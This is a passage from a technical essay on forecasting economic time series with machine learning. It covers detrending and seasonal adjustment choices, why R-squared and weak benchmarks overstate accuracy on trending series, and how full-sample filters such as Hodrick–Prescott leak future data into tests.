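The result for the curved trend comes from fitting a straight line to a curve. Suppose a series grows as $0.002t^2$. A least-squares line through the first 200 observations is about 13 too low at the last of them and about 24 too low 25 periods later. Adding the latest one-period change to the last observation 25 times gives a forecast that is about 1.3 too low. Differencing is more accurate here because it uses the current slope instead of the average slope over the whole sample.

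For the series with breaks, networks trained on raw data had errors almost 20 per cent larger than those trained on either form of adjusted data. Models whose only input was a time index did even worse, ranking last or second to last for every process.

Qi and Zhang also forecast the logarithm of real US gross national product (GNP) from 1947 to 2001, using 169 quarters for training. Differencing reduced the root mean squared error by 22 to 25 per cent compared with raw data, depending on the horizon. Subtracting a linear trend was the worst strategy. The GNP data were already seasonally adjusted, so this tests only the treatment of trend, and it covers one series with 25 test quarters.

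They concluded that forecasters using neural networks should difference a series first, whether or not it has a unit root. This advice goes slightly beyond their results, because subtracting a line was significantly better when the trend was straight. But few economic series follow one straight line for decades, so differencing is a reasonable default for the small networks they tested.

By 2010, many researchers treated the value of seasonal adjustment as settled. In *An Empirical Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2010), Ahmed, Atiya and colleagues left seasonal adjustment out of their comparison because others had already studied it. They tested differencing and moving averages with eight machine-learning models on about a thousand monthly business series, and found that preprocessing could have a large effect on accuracy.

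### Recurrent networks and STL

In the largest test of seasonal adjustment in neural networks, Hewamalage and colleagues trained one recurrent network on many series at once, with and without STL. Recurrent networks process a series one step at a time and retain information from earlier steps. The table gives the mean sMAPE of the design they recommend.

| Data | Number of series | With STL | Without STL |
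|---|---|---|---|
| CIF 2016, monthly, partly banking data | 72 | 10.40 | 15.27 |
| M3, monthly business data | 1,428 | 14.44 | 17.97 |
| M4, monthly business data | 48,000 | 14.13 | 17.71 |
| Tourism, monthly | 366 | 21.12 | 25.24 |
| NN5, daily cash withdrawals | 111 | 21.61 | 26.28 |
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 997 | 47.14 | 45.90 |

STL reduced the error by 16 to 32 per cent on the four monthly datasets. On the cash withdrawals, a longer input window closed most of the gap (21.54 against 22.66), and the difference across all designs was not significant. Those series share the same weekly pattern and dates, so one network can learn the pattern from all of them. On the page views, which have little seasonality, the networks without STL were slightly better.

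The monthly gains do not come from seasonal adjustment alone, because the networks with STL also had a local trend value subtracted from their inputs and targets. The other networks trained on data that Hewamalage and colleagues had only rescaled and logged. The adjustment also did not make networks the best choice for business data. On M4, ARIMA scored 13.08 and the best network 13.38 (lower is better).

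In *STL Decomposition of Time Series Can Benefit Forecasting Done by Statistical Methods*, Ouyang, Ravier and Jabloun (2021) forecast 332 monthly industry series up to 24 months ahead and concluded that STL helped statistical methods but harmed machine-learning ones. For the machine-learning models, however, the experiment compared STL with another seasonal adjustment, not with raw data. The baseline versions had their seasonality removed by classical decomposition, which averages each month's ratio to a moving-average trend, and all versions trained on first differences.

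The results at different forecast horizons also cast doubt on the harm. The table shows scores for the random forest and the Theta method, a statistical method equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with drift. Each score is the average of sMAPE and MASE, both measured relative to a no-change forecast of adjusted data, so lower is better.

| Months ahead | Forest, classical adjustment | Forest, STL | Theta | Theta with STL |
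|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 1.145 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| 6 | 0.974 | 1.195 | 0.736 | 0.660 |
| 12 | 1.067 | 1.079 | 0.794 | 0.747 |
| 18 | 1.153 | 1.321 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| 24 | 1.210 | 1.205 | 0.866 | 0.836 |

The forest's pattern holds for all five machine-learning methods. With STL, their scores were 5 to 23 per cent worse at 1, 6 and 18 months, but within about 2 per cent of the baseline at 12 and 24. A mistake in restoring the seasonal component could cause this. If a program adds back the last $h$ seasonal effects in the training data, instead of those for the same calendar months, the effects match the forecast months only when $h$ is a multiple of 12. The statistical methods ran in different software and show no such pattern. Ouyang and colleagues' suggestion that seasonal data may be easier for machine-learning models to fit would not explain why the harm mostly disappears at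 12 and 24 months.

### A controlled test of ten treatments

Malla and Hu compared ten treatments, including no treatment, on 18 simulated processes, each a weekly series of 220 observations with a possible 52-week season. They then forecast 4, 12 and 24 weeks ahead with four statistical models (an autoregression, ARIMA, exponential smoothing and a structural model with a changing trend) and with LightGBM using 12 lags. With 13 repetitions, this gave 35,099 forecasts. They estimated every treatment on training data only, which rules out trend leakage.

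They also applied the same treatments and models to nine real series, one of weekly passenger numbers at US airport checkpoints and eight of Walmart food sales. The table gives the mean MASE for both experiments.

| Treatment | Simulated series | Nine real series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.984 | 1.176 |
| Subtracting STL components | 1.764 | 1.300 |
| Subtracting a fitted line | 1.811 | 1.199 |
| Seasonal differencing | 1.841 | 2.017 |
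| Fractional differencing | 2.061 | 1.333 |
| First differencing | 2.065 | 1.459 |
| Logarithm, then seasonal differencing | 2.216 | not given |
| Logarithm | 2.226 | 1.620 |
| Box–Cox transformation | 2.227 | 1.302 |
| Logarithm, then first differencing | 2.346 | 1.754 |

The Box–Cox transformation is a family of power transformations that includes the logarithm. On the simulated data, three treatments gave better forecasts on average than no treatment. STL gave the largest gain, but it was not statistically significant. The poor results for logarithms are weak evidence about how they would work on growing economic series, because none of the simulated trends was exponential. A model that extends a straight line in logs forecasts exponential growth, which is wrong for a series that grows by a constant amount.

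The averages conceal large differences between types of series.

| Simulated series | None | First differencing | Fitted line | Seasonal differencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.88 | 1.15 | 0.88 | 1.28 |
| Trend-stationary | 2.79 | 2.08 | 1.95 | 1.02 |
| Difference-stationary | 2.46 | 2.51 | 2.31 | 3.75 |
| Near unit root | 2.25 | 2.45 | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Fixed seasonal pattern | 3.32 | 4.34 | 3.58 | 0.94 |
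| Seasonal unit root | 3.02 | 4.06 | 3.20 | 0.44 |
| Break in level or slope | 1.56 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 |

Seasonal differencing cut the error by 72 per cent for series with a fixed seasonal pattern and by 85 per cent for series with a seasonal unit root. But none of the four statistical models had a seasonal term, and LightGBM's 12 lags covered less than a quarter of the 52-week cycle. Without differencing, the models therefore had almost no way to learn the seasonal pattern. With a seasonal lag or calendar features, the gain from differencing would probably have been much smaller.

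For each process, Malla and Hu specified in advance which treatments suited it, such as a fitted line for a linear trend. Matched treatments had a mean MASE of 1.725, compared with 2.105 for mismatched ones. Matched treatments beat no treatment in 53.8 per cent of cases, and mismatched ones did so in 34.6 per cent. These percentages are a fairer comparison than the means because some processes are easier to forecast than others under any treatment. Both percentages are somewhat too low, since the two groups together contain all 35,099 forecasts, including the untreated ones, which cannot beat themselves.

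Seasonal differencing was also less accurate than no treatment at four weeks, with a mean MASE of 1.455 compared with 1.203, but more accurate at 24 weeks, with 2.333 compared with 2.965.

Malla and Hu also asked whether making a series more stationary explains the gains. They scored each treated series from 0 to 1 on tests for a stable mean, then related those scores to forecast error. Differencing raised the score by 0.157 and detrending by 0.177, but differencing increased the average MASE by 0.122 while detrending reduced it by 0.196. With the treatment held constant, a one-point higher score was associated with a MASE only about 0.05 lower. These are associations, but they show that a series can pass a stationarity test after a treatment that makes it harder to forecast.

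On the nine real series, leaving the data untreated gave the lowest average error, but the results differed between airport passengers and food sales. Seasonal differencing reduced the error for airport passengers by 18 per cent, from 3.501 to 2.869. For the food sales, which had weak trends and weak seasonality, the error was 0.868 with fractional differencing and 0.886 without treatment. Judging from the pooled figures, seasonal differencing gave an error of about 1.9 on the food sales, more than twice the error without treatment.

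The experiment is a limited guide to economic forecasting with machine learning. It includes one boosted-tree model and no neural networks, and the published averages combine that model's results with those of the four statistical models. The real data contain no output, employment or price series.

### Why the verdicts on differencing differ

Qi and Zhang recommend differencing almost always, while Malla and Hu found it worse than no treatment on average. Much of the disagreement comes from the models. Qi and Zhang used small networks with no built-in way to extend a trend, whereas the four statistical models in Malla and Hu's experiment could all handle a trend themselves. The ARIMA model already took one difference, so differencing the data first meant differencing twice. Exponential smoothing and the structural model could also project a trend in the changes, which becomes an accelerating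 path once the forecaster adds the changes up.

The rest of the difference between the two studies' results comes from the series they used. All eight of Qi and Zhang's processes had a trend or a root close to 1, whereas Malla and Hu included several with no trend. Differencing hurt accuracy most on series with a seasonal pattern, raising the error from 3.32 to 4.34 when the pattern was fixed.

Where the two studies overlap, they agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that differencing gave better forecasts than raw data for trend-stationary series and for series with breaks. In Malla and Hu's experiment, the error for trend-stationary series was 2.79 with no treatment, 2.08 after differencing and 1.95 after subtracting a line, so their summary that differencing worsens accuracy for these series holds only in comparison with subtracting a line. For difference-stationary series,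 differencing didn't improve accuracy in their experiment because the statistical models already allowed for the accumulating shocks.

A forecaster using trees or a small network on a growing economic series can learn more about trends from Qi and Zhang, and more about the harm of differencing by habit from Malla and Hu.

### Models that normalise their own input

Many recent neural networks do part of the adjustment internally. For each input window, the model subtracts the mean $m$, divides by the standard deviation $s$, forecasts on that scale and reverses the steps:

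$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m}{s}, \qquad \hat y_{n+h} = m + s\,\hat z_{n+h}$$

Pretrained forecasting models, which learn from large collections of series, commonly do something similar so that one model can handle both series measured in thousands and series measured in billions.

Normalising a window does not remove its trend. In the example series, the last eight training quarters have a mean of 173 and a standard deviation of 5.9. The highest of them, 182, normalises to 1.5, and the next value, 186, to 2.2. The model still has to forecast a value higher than any in its window, so detrending first could help.

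Normalisation can also remove too much, which researchers call over-stationarisation. For example, unemployment rates of 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 per cent in one country and 9.0, 9.1, 9.2 and 9.3 per cent in another become identical after normalisation, so a model given nothing else must forecast the same change for both. If high unemployment tends to fall back, normalisation has removed useful information about the level. Malla and Hu compare this with the harm from indiscriminate differencing, although they tested no such models. Some designs address the problem by learning how to normalise instead of applying a fixed rule.

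Evidence on whether to detrend before using a pretrained model is harder to find. Kreusel and colleagues compared calendar features on four pretrained models but did not compare trend treatments. That comparison still needs to be done on economic data, because results from the small networks of 2008 are a poor guide to models that have already been trained on many other series with trends and seasonal patterns.

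### Choosing by validation

Malla and Hu compared five ways of choosing a treatment. They measured each by its regret, which is how much the chosen treatment's error exceeded that of the best treatment for that series and horizon.

| Way of choosing | Mean MASE | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest error on held-out data | 1.508 | 0.370 |
| Unit-root tests | 1.789 | 0.652 |
| Always subtract a line | 1.811 | 0.674 |
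| Never treat | 1.984 | 0.847 |
| Always difference | 2.065 | 0.927 |

Choosing the detrending method on held-out data cut regret by 43 per cent compared with choosing it by unit-root tests. The tests were barely better than always subtracting a straight-line trend.

The advantage of held-out data may be overstated. The selector picked the treatment with the lowest error on "the shortest held-out horizon", and Malla and Hu describe no validation period separate from the test data. If the selector used the four-week test scores, its regret at that horizon would be zero by construction. Its choices for 12 and 24 weeks would also have relied on data leaked from the last four weeks of those test periods.

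Luck can distort the comparison of treatments even with a separate validation period. Suppose ten treatments are equally good, and each one's measured MASE has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten scores will on average be about 0.31 below the true value. Picking that treatment does no harm, since all ten are equally good, but its validation score exaggerates its accuracy. If one treatment really is better by 0.1, errors of this size will often make another one score better.

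In Malla and Hu's tests on real series, one short held-out segment could favour a treatment that then forecast poorly. They recommend leaving short series untreated by default. That advice suits models that handle trends themselves, as four of their five did, but not a decision tree on a growing series, because the tree cannot forecast above the highest value in its training data, however long the validation period is.

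## High fit that comes from the trend alone

Held-out data help a forecaster choose a treatment only if the score separates good forecasts from poor ones. R-squared often fails to do this on a growing series. Leakage can inflate it, but so can the trend, even when the forecaster has used no data from after the forecast origin.

### R-squared on a growing series

Take the trend line of the running example and replace its seasonal effects with random noise:

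$$y_t = 100 + 2t + e_t$$

The noise $e_t$ has a standard deviation of 4 and is independent from one period to the next. A forecaster uses the no-change forecast to predict 40 test periods, one step ahead each time. Each error is $2 + e_t - e_{t-1}$, so the mean squared error is $4 + 16 + 16 = 36$.

R-squared, as most software calculates it, compares that 36 with the variance of the test values around their own mean. Over 40 periods, a line with slope 2 has a variance of $2^2(40^2-1)/12 = 533$, and the noise adds 16:

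$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{36}{549} \approx 0.93$$

The no-change forecast assumes no growth, yet it scores 0.93 because the benchmark is a flat line through the middle of the test period, 39 above the trend at the start and 39 below it at the end. The benchmark's typical error grows with the length of the test, so the same forecast, with the same typical error, scores about 0.4 over 12 test periods and 0.99 over 120. If the benchmark is instead the average of 40 training periods, the score over the 40 test periods rises to 0.995.

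When the same forecasts are scored on changes, the no-change forecast always predicts zero. Its errors stay the same, because the last known value is subtracted from both the forecast and the outcome. But the changes have a variance of only 32, so R-squared is $1 - 36/32 = -0.125$. It is negative because the forecast misses the average growth of 2 per period.

| One-step forecast | Mean squared error | R-squared on levels | R-squared on changes |
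|---|---|---|---|
| The true line, $100 + 2t$ | 16 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Last value plus 2 | 32 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Last value (no change) | 36 | 0.93 | −0.125 |
| Value from four periods ago | 96 | 0.83 | −2.00 |

Even using the value from four periods earlier as the forecast gives an R-squared of 0.83 on levels. The true trend line is the best possible forecast here, yet its R-squared on changes is only 0.50 because half of the variance in changes is unpredictable noise. A low R-squared on changes therefore does not prove that a model is bad.

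In *On R-squared and economic prediction*, a post on the blog Econbrowser, the economist James Hamilton regressed the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, on its value a month earlier, using data from 1953 to 2013. The adjusted R-squared was 0.997. When he rewrote the same model with the monthly change as the target, R-squared fell almost to zero, although every residual stayed the same. The first R-squared was high because the residuals were small compared with the index's distance from its sample mean. In December 2013 the index stood at 1,808 against a mean of 459, a squared distance of about 1.8 million (the post misprints this as 182,000), while the average squared residual was about 625.

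Slow movement can be enough to produce a high R-squared, even in a series without a lasting trend. Hamilton's second example is the interest rate on ten-year US Treasury bonds, which ended the period not far from its 1950s level. A regression on the previous three months had an R-squared of 0.992 for the rate but 0.136 for its change.

### Near-perfect fit on share prices

Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, checked whether near-perfect scores of this kind reflect any skill. They forecast the S&P 500's next-day close for 966 trading days, from September 2021 to July 2025. The inputs were the latest close, three indicators calculated from past prices, and five financial and economic measures, including the unemployment rate. They fitted five linear regressions and 24 recurrent network designs, and trained each network design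 30 times from different random starting points.

| Forecast | Root mean squared error (index points) | Correlation with actual level |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 53.16 | 0.9973 |
| Best plain recurrent network | 53.97 | 0.9972 |
| Best LSTM | 54.06 | 0.9972 |
| Best linear regression | 54.63 | 0.9971 |

The network figures are averages over the 30 runs, and no design's average beat the no-change forecast. Elsewhere, the paper gives the best network's error as 54.62, which would put it further behind. Sitaula and Opitz also averaged the forecasts of ten copies of each of two leading designs. This reduced the errors to 53.71 and 53.90, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from the no-change forecast.

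One of the 180 runs of the single-layer plain networks reached 52.99, so a researcher who reported only the best run could have claimed a small improvement. The study covers one index, one horizon and one training-test split, but it clearly shows that using the last known price alone as the forecast can give a correlation above 0.997.

Correlation also doesn't detect constant bias. A forecast that was 500 points too high every day would have the same correlation if those 500 points were subtracted. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that the measure can favour a heavily biased model.

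High scores on price levels are common in published work. *Deep learning for Stock Market Prediction* (2020) compared nine tree and neural-network models on four groups of shares, up to 30 days ahead, and reported R-squared values of 0.996 to 0.999 for random forests. On the S&P 500 test above, the no-change forecast has an R-squared of about 0.995. A model can score this high without improving on the latest price, so a reader needs the no-change error on the same data to judge whether the model is useful.

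### A trend where there is none

The series $100 + 2t$ has a real trend, but a line can also fit fairly well to a series that has none. In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang (1983) regressed a random walk without drift on time. Such a series adds an independent shock to its previous value and has no tendency to rise or fall. R-squared was still about 0.44. The shocks accumulate, so the walk usually ends some way from where it began, and a line can follow much of that movement. R-squared did not depend on the length of the sample, because a long random walk looks like a short one drawn on a larger scale. Standard tests for a trend find one far too often in such series, and the usual correction for autocorrelated errors only partly fixes this.

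The residuals varied only about 14 per cent as much as the original series, whereas an R-squared of 0.44 leaves 56 per cent of the variation unexplained. The two figures probably differ because they measure the original variation from different baselines. If one measures the random walk's variation from its starting value instead of its sample mean, the theoretical ratio is 2/15, or 13 per cent.

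Subtracting the fitted line from a random walk also leaves residuals that look like a cycle. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, found that the strongest cycle in these residuals has a period of 0.83 times the sample length. It would last about 33 years in 40 years of quarterly data, and about 17 in 20 years of data. A real cycle would stay the same length as the sample grew. A model trained on these residuals can fit the cycle closely and then forecast a turning point that the data don't support. The best forecast of a driftless random walk is its last value.

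Pollock (2014), in *Cycles, Syllogisms and Semantics*, accepts that such cycles are spurious in a random walk but denies that economies are random walks. He argues that limits on capacity and resources push output back after a boom, and that deviations from steady growth are what people ordinarily mean by booms and slumps. He adds that the comparison with a random walk starts to fail once the detrended data contain more than two or three major cycles. As a rough check, forecasters can therefore count the cycles in the training period. A fluctuation that has recurred five or six times is much better evidence of a pattern worth modelling than one long swing, which may be spurious.

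### Unrelated series that seem to predict each other

The same problem arises when a forecaster adds other economic series as features. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 observations long, and regressed one on the other. A test at the 5 per cent level found a relationship in 76 of 100 runs, when it should have found one in about five. With five unrelated explanatory series, the count rose to 96, and the average adjusted R-squared rose from 0.26 to 0.59. When they used changes instead of levels, the test found a relationship in two to ten of 100 runs, and the average R-squared was close to zero.

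Granger and Newbold also cite a 1971 study that explained UK consumption from 1947 to 1962 by the money stock and autonomous expenditure, the part of spending that does not depend on current income. The adjusted R-squared was 0.99 when the regression used levels and −0.03 when it used changes. This does not prove that money and consumption are unrelated, because the sample has only 16 years and differencing removes any long-run link between the levels. Granger and Newbold suggest building models on both levels and changes and interpreting the two together.

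Subtracting a fitted line from each series first does not prevent spurious correlation. Nelson and Kang found that it also occurs between pairs of detrended random walks.

A test on later data often fails to expose a false relationship while the trends last. Suppose a second series, $x_t = 50 + 3t + u_t$, has nothing in common with $y_t$ except that both grow. Its noise $u_t$ has a standard deviation of 3. A regression of $y_t$ on the previous period's $x$ gives a slope of about 2/3. Ignoring errors in the estimated coefficients, the forecast error is $e_t - \tfrac{2}{3}u_{t-1}$, with a mean squared error of $16 + 4 = 20$. The out-of-sample R-squared is 0.96, and the mean squared error is lower than for the no-change forecast (36) or the last value plus 2 (32).

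The second series helps only because it tracks time. A line fitted to time does better, with a mean squared error of 16, so $x$ adds nothing. If $x$ levels off while $y$ keeps growing, the forecast falls behind by another 2 each period and is 40 too low after 20 periods.

In *Spurious forecasts?*, Martínez-Rivera, Ventosa-Santaulària and Vera-Valdés (2010) prove that, in large samples, forecasts from a regression between variables that are independent of each other can perform as well as those from a correctly specified regression. The criteria they analyse include root mean squared error and R-squared. So a good test score can support using the forecast for a while, but it is weak evidence that one series drives the other.

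### Benchmarks and scales that show skill

The simplest remedy is to divide the model's error by that of a simple forecast made from the same origins over the same horizons. The no-change forecast suits series that behave like random walks, such as share prices. For a growing series, the model should also be compared with a forecast of the last value plus drift. For a seasonal series, Hewamalage and colleagues recommend the seasonal naive forecast. If the model uses other trending series as features, it should also be compared with a line fitted to time.

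A weak benchmark can overstate a model's accuracy as much as R-squared does. In the earlier series, $y_t = 100 + 2t + e_t$, a no-change forecast of all 40 test periods from one fixed origin falls steadily behind and has a root mean squared error of 47.4. A model that starts on the trend but puts the slope at 1.5 has an error of 12.4, which is 74 per cent lower, even though it underestimates growth by a quarter. A drift forecast that adds the correct 2 per period to the last known value has an error of 5.7, less than half the model's.

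Evaluations should report scores on changes as well as on levels. For a forecast several periods ahead, the relevant change is from the forecast origin to the target date. With seasonal data, a model can score well on monthly changes merely by reproducing the usual December rise in sales. In the running quarterly example, repeating last year's change for the same quarter gives a perfect R-squared on changes. Scoring changes from a year earlier, or comparing the model with the seasonal naive forecast, avoids crediting it for the seasonal pattern alone.

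Plots of levels are a poor way to judge forecast accuracy. A one-step no-change forecast is the actual series shifted by one period, so its line on a chart stays close to the actual one. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that viewers judge the forecast by the small horizontal gap between the two lines, but the error is the vertical gap.

Errors should be measured in original units, after the inverse transformation, because a constant error of 0.5 in each quarter's forecast change accumulates to an average error of 2.25 in the level over eight quarters. Scores on different transformed scales cannot be used to rank treatments, since an error of 0.02 in logarithms is not directly comparable to an error of 3 dollars.

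Forecasts must also be scored against the real prices. Sitaula and Opitz criticise studies that smooth the test prices before scoring, and estimate that smoothing can lower the reported error by 10 to 20 index points without improving the forecast of any real price.

Users need forecasts of levels, because a retailer, for example, orders stock for next month's sales, not for the change in sales. One reader of Hamilton's post was right, in this sense, to object that share prices are highly predictable and only their changes are not. But nearly all of that predictability comes from last month's price, which the user already has.

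A forecaster can still publish a forecast of the level with its typical error in dollars or jobs. One step ahead, the error in the level equals the error in the change. The no-change forecast's average error of 0.8 per cent on the S&P 500 may be good enough for a budget, but the user still needs to know whether a model was needed to achieve it.

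## How preprocessing on the full sample lets future data in

Preprocessing can put test data into a forecast when the forecaster detrends, smooths, seasonally adjusts or rescales the whole series before setting the test period aside. Comparing the model with a no-change forecast does not expose the problem, because the leaked information does lower the model's error. A growing level or a weak benchmark can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is, but this can happen even when the forecast uses only past data.

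The mistake is easy to make by accident because a typical smoothing function returns a column the same length as its input, with nothing to show which values were calculated using later data.

### A trend line fitted to every quarter

If the running example has no seasonal effects and stops growing after quarter 40, the series climbs by 2 a quarter to 180, then stays there for the eight test quarters. A line fitted to quarters 1 to 40 recovers $100 + 2t$ exactly and gives forecasts of 182, 184 and so on up to 196. The errors run from 2 to 16, and the mean absolute error is 9.0.

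If a forecaster fits the line to all 48 quarters, the slope is 1.83, because the fit now includes the eight flat quarters. The mean absolute error over those eight quarters is about 4.8.

| Quarter | Actual | Line from quarters 1–40 | Line from all 48 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 180 | 182 | 177.8 |
| 43 | 180 | 186 | 181.4 |
| 45 | 180 | 190 | 185.1 |
| 48 | 180 | 196 | 190.6 |

The 46 per cent fall in error does not come from anything a model has learned. If growth had continued at 2 a quarter, the two lines would be identical and the scores equal. A full-sample line therefore lowers the measured error most when the trend changes during the test period, which is when a real forecast would fail and a test without future data would show the failure.

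How much of the gain shows up in the final score depends on the model used to forecast the remainder. Under the full-sample line, the remainder in quarter 40 is 4.1. A model that forecasts a remainder of zero keeps the whole gain, while one that carries 4.1 forward has a mean absolute error of 8.3 and gains very little. The leak can therefore change how models rank by improving some scores much more than others.

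### Centred averages

Smoothers can leak more precisely than a line does. A centred three-month average at month $t$ is

$$m_t = \frac{y_{t-1} + y_t + y_{t+1}}{3}$$

and rearranging it gives next month's value exactly:

$$y_{t+1} = 3m_t - y_t - y_{t-1}$$

Suppose the last two months were 100 and 104 and the three-month average centred on the latest month is 103. Next month must then be $309 - 204 = 105$. A linear regression with $m_t$, $y_t$ and $y_{t-1}$ as features will find the coefficients 3, −1 and −1 and make no errors in training or testing. Replacing $m_t$ with the remainder $y_t - m_t$ makes no difference, since the model can recover $m_t$ from the remainder and $y_t$.

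Longer averages leak values from further ahead. The usual trend for monthly data is a 13-month centred average, with a weight of 1/24 on the first and last months and 1/12 on the eleven between them. The trend value for five months ago includes next month, and the forecaster already knows the other twelve months in it, so they can solve for next month's value. They can then use the trend value for four months ago to find the month after that, and continue up to the current trend value to recover the next six months. Solving this way multiplies any rounding error in the trend by 24, so a model working from rounded figures would recover those months only roughly, but even rough values are a large advantage.

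Nobody can compute $m_t$ at the forecast origin, so in real use the advantage disappears, and the model may do worse than if it had never had the feature. If the forecaster substitutes the average of the last two months, 102, the learned rule gives $306 - 204 = 102$, which is below the latest value even though the series is rising.

### The Hodrick–Prescott filter

The Hodrick–Prescott filter, which Robert Hodrick and Edward Prescott proposed in 1981, chooses the trend values $g_t$ that minimise

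$$\sum_t (y_t - g_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_t \left[(g_t - g_{t-1}) - (g_{t-1} - g_{t-2})\right]^2$$

The first sum penalises the trend's distance from the data, and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. With $\lambda = 0$ the trend is the series itself, and as $\lambda$ grows the trend approaches a straight line fitted by least squares. For quarterly data, economists almost always set $\lambda$ to 1,600.

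Each trend value depends on every observation because the second sum ties neighbouring trend values together. Away from the ends of the sample, setting the derivative with respect to $g_t$ to zero gives

$$g_t + \lambda\left(g_{t-2} - 4g_{t-1} + 6g_t - 4g_{t+1} + g_{t+2}\right) = y_t$$

The trend today depends on the trend two quarters ahead, which depends on the trend two quarters after that, and so on to the end of the data. The computer therefore has to solve the equations for all quarters at once.

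With three observations and $\lambda = 1$, the first trend value is $(6y_1 + 2y_2 - y_3)/7$. If the data are 100, 102 and 104, the trend equals the data. If the third observation is 111 instead, the trend becomes 99, 104 and 110, so changing a value two periods later lowers the first trend value by 1.

Hamilton (2016), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, calculated how quickly the influence of future observations on a filtered value fades. At $\lambda = 1{,}600$, their weights halve about every six quarters and are close to zero after 15 years. Most of the leaked information therefore comes from the next few years of data, the period a forecaster usually wants to predict.

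Hamilton also objects more broadly that the filter creates patterns. Changes in US share prices and consumption are hard to predict from their own past, as economic theory suggests they should be. After he applied the filter, the cyclical parts of both series were highly predictable from their own past values and from each other. A machine-learning model trained on such a cycle can forecast it well, but the accuracy comes from the filter.

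Hamilton also disputes the customary smoothing parameter of 1,600 for quarterly data. Hodrick and Prescott chose it by assuming that a large quarterly movement would be about 5 per cent in the cycle and an eighth of a per cent in the trend's growth rate. The ratio of 5 to 1/8 is 40, and its square is 1,600. When Hamilton estimated the parameter from common macroeconomic series, he got values of around 1 or lower.

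### Filters that use only the past

The obvious way to keep future data out of the trend is to run the Hodrick–Prescott filter separately for each date, using only the data up to that date, and keep the last trend value. James Stock and Mark Watson used this one-sided version in 1999. Rerunning the filter for every date is slow for long series, and *Successive one-sided Hodrick-Prescott filter with incremental filtering algorithm* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to update the previous solution when an observation arrives.

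The two-sided and one-sided trends can differ greatly over the same years. Hamilton's two-sided trend for US share prices is almost flat through the 2000s, so the booms and crashes all count as cycle. The one-sided trend rises in expansions and falls in recessions, because an observer in early 2009 could not know that prices were about to recover.

The one-sided version keeps future data out, but economists have criticised it as a trend estimate. Wolf, Mokinski and Schüler (2020), in *On adjusting the one-sided Hodrick-Prescott filter*, showed that it leaves more slow movement in the cycle than the two-sided filter does and shrinks the fluctuations it should extract. They recommend lowering $\lambda$ and rescaling the cycle. Ganev (2020), in *Real-Time vs. Full-Sample Performance of One-Sided and Two-Sided HP Filters*, applied both versions to the GDP of 27 EU countries. He concluded that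 the two-sided filter is biased at the end of the sample and that the one-sided filter spreads this bias over the whole series.

Hamilton's formulas show the source of the end-of-sample problem. In the middle of a long quarterly sample, each observation has a weight of 5.6 per cent in the trend value for its own date. At the end, the weight is 20 per cent, because there are no later observations to include. A one-sided trend consists entirely of such end values, so it follows the data more closely and leaves a smaller cycle.

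Filters that use only past data also tend to react late. *Forecasting on the Accuracy-Timeliness Frontier* (Wildi, 2026) gives an example in which the most accurate five-step-ahead forecast has a correlation of 0.86 with the current value and only 0.51 with the value it is meant to predict. Making the forecast move four periods earlier cut its correlation with the target to 0.26. A two-sided filter appears to avoid this trade-off only because it uses the future values being forecast.

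For quarterly data, Hamilton's own method is to regress the value eight quarters ahead on a constant and the four latest values:

$$y_{t+8} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 y_t + \beta_2 y_{t-1} + \beta_3 y_{t-2} + \beta_4 y_{t-3} + v_{t+8}$$

The fitted value is the trend and the residual $v_{t+8}$ is the cycle. He proves that the residual is stationary for any series that becomes stationary after up to four differences, so the user need not know which kind of trend the series has. Forecasters also need no separate trend forecast for the inverse transformation, because the trend for the next eight quarters is already available at the forecast origin. *A Synthetic Business Cycle Approach to Counterfactual Analysis with Nonstationary Macroeconomic Data* (2025) favours the regression for a similar reason, since its method has to extend a trend beyond the data used to estimate it.

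The regression can still leak future data if the forecaster estimates its coefficients on the full sample. Hamilton concedes this and notes that the effect vanishes as the sample grows. The simple eight-quarter change, $y_{t+8} - y_t$, avoids this leak because it has no coefficients to estimate. For US employment, he found that it gave nearly the same cycle as the regression.

His filter has drawbacks too. In the series that stops growing at quarter 40, the eight-quarter change is 16 until then, falls by 2 a quarter, and reaches 0 in quarter 48, so a permanent halt in growth looks like a two-year slide into a slump. The eight-quarter change also removes any cycle exactly two years long. If the true trend is a straight line, the estimated trend includes the average of the last four disturbances, and shocks that last longer than two years count partly as trend.

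*Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (2025) reports that economic series remained quite persistent after Hamilton's filter, though less so than before. This persistence is a drawback for someone who wants a clean cycle, but a forecaster can use it to predict the filtered series.

In response to criticism of the Hodrick–Prescott filter, Peter Phillips and Zhentao Shi proposed applying it repeatedly to what remains after each pass, to extract any trend the first pass missed. Liu and colleagues point out that this "boosted" version still uses later data. It may describe history better, but it is still unsafe for building forecast inputs.

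### Seasonal factors

A forecaster who runs STL or X-13 on the whole series leaks the test period through the seasonal factors. The simplest case is a December effect estimated as the average gap between December and the trend. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be those gaps in $N$ successive years, and let the last one fall in the test period. Then

$$x_N - \bar{x}_N = \frac{N-1}{N}\left(x_N - \bar{x}_{N-1}\right)$$

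where $\bar{x}_N$ is the average including the test December and $\bar{x}_{N-1}$ the average without it. The left side is the error with leakage and the bracket on the right is the honest error, so leakage shrinks the error by a share of $1/N$.

If the seasonal effect is an average over three Decembers, including the test December, a strike that cuts sales by 9 in that month lowers the estimated December effect by 3. Adding the effect back to the forecast then removes a third of the error the strike would have caused. The reduction is 10 per cent with ten Decembers and 2.5 per cent with 40.

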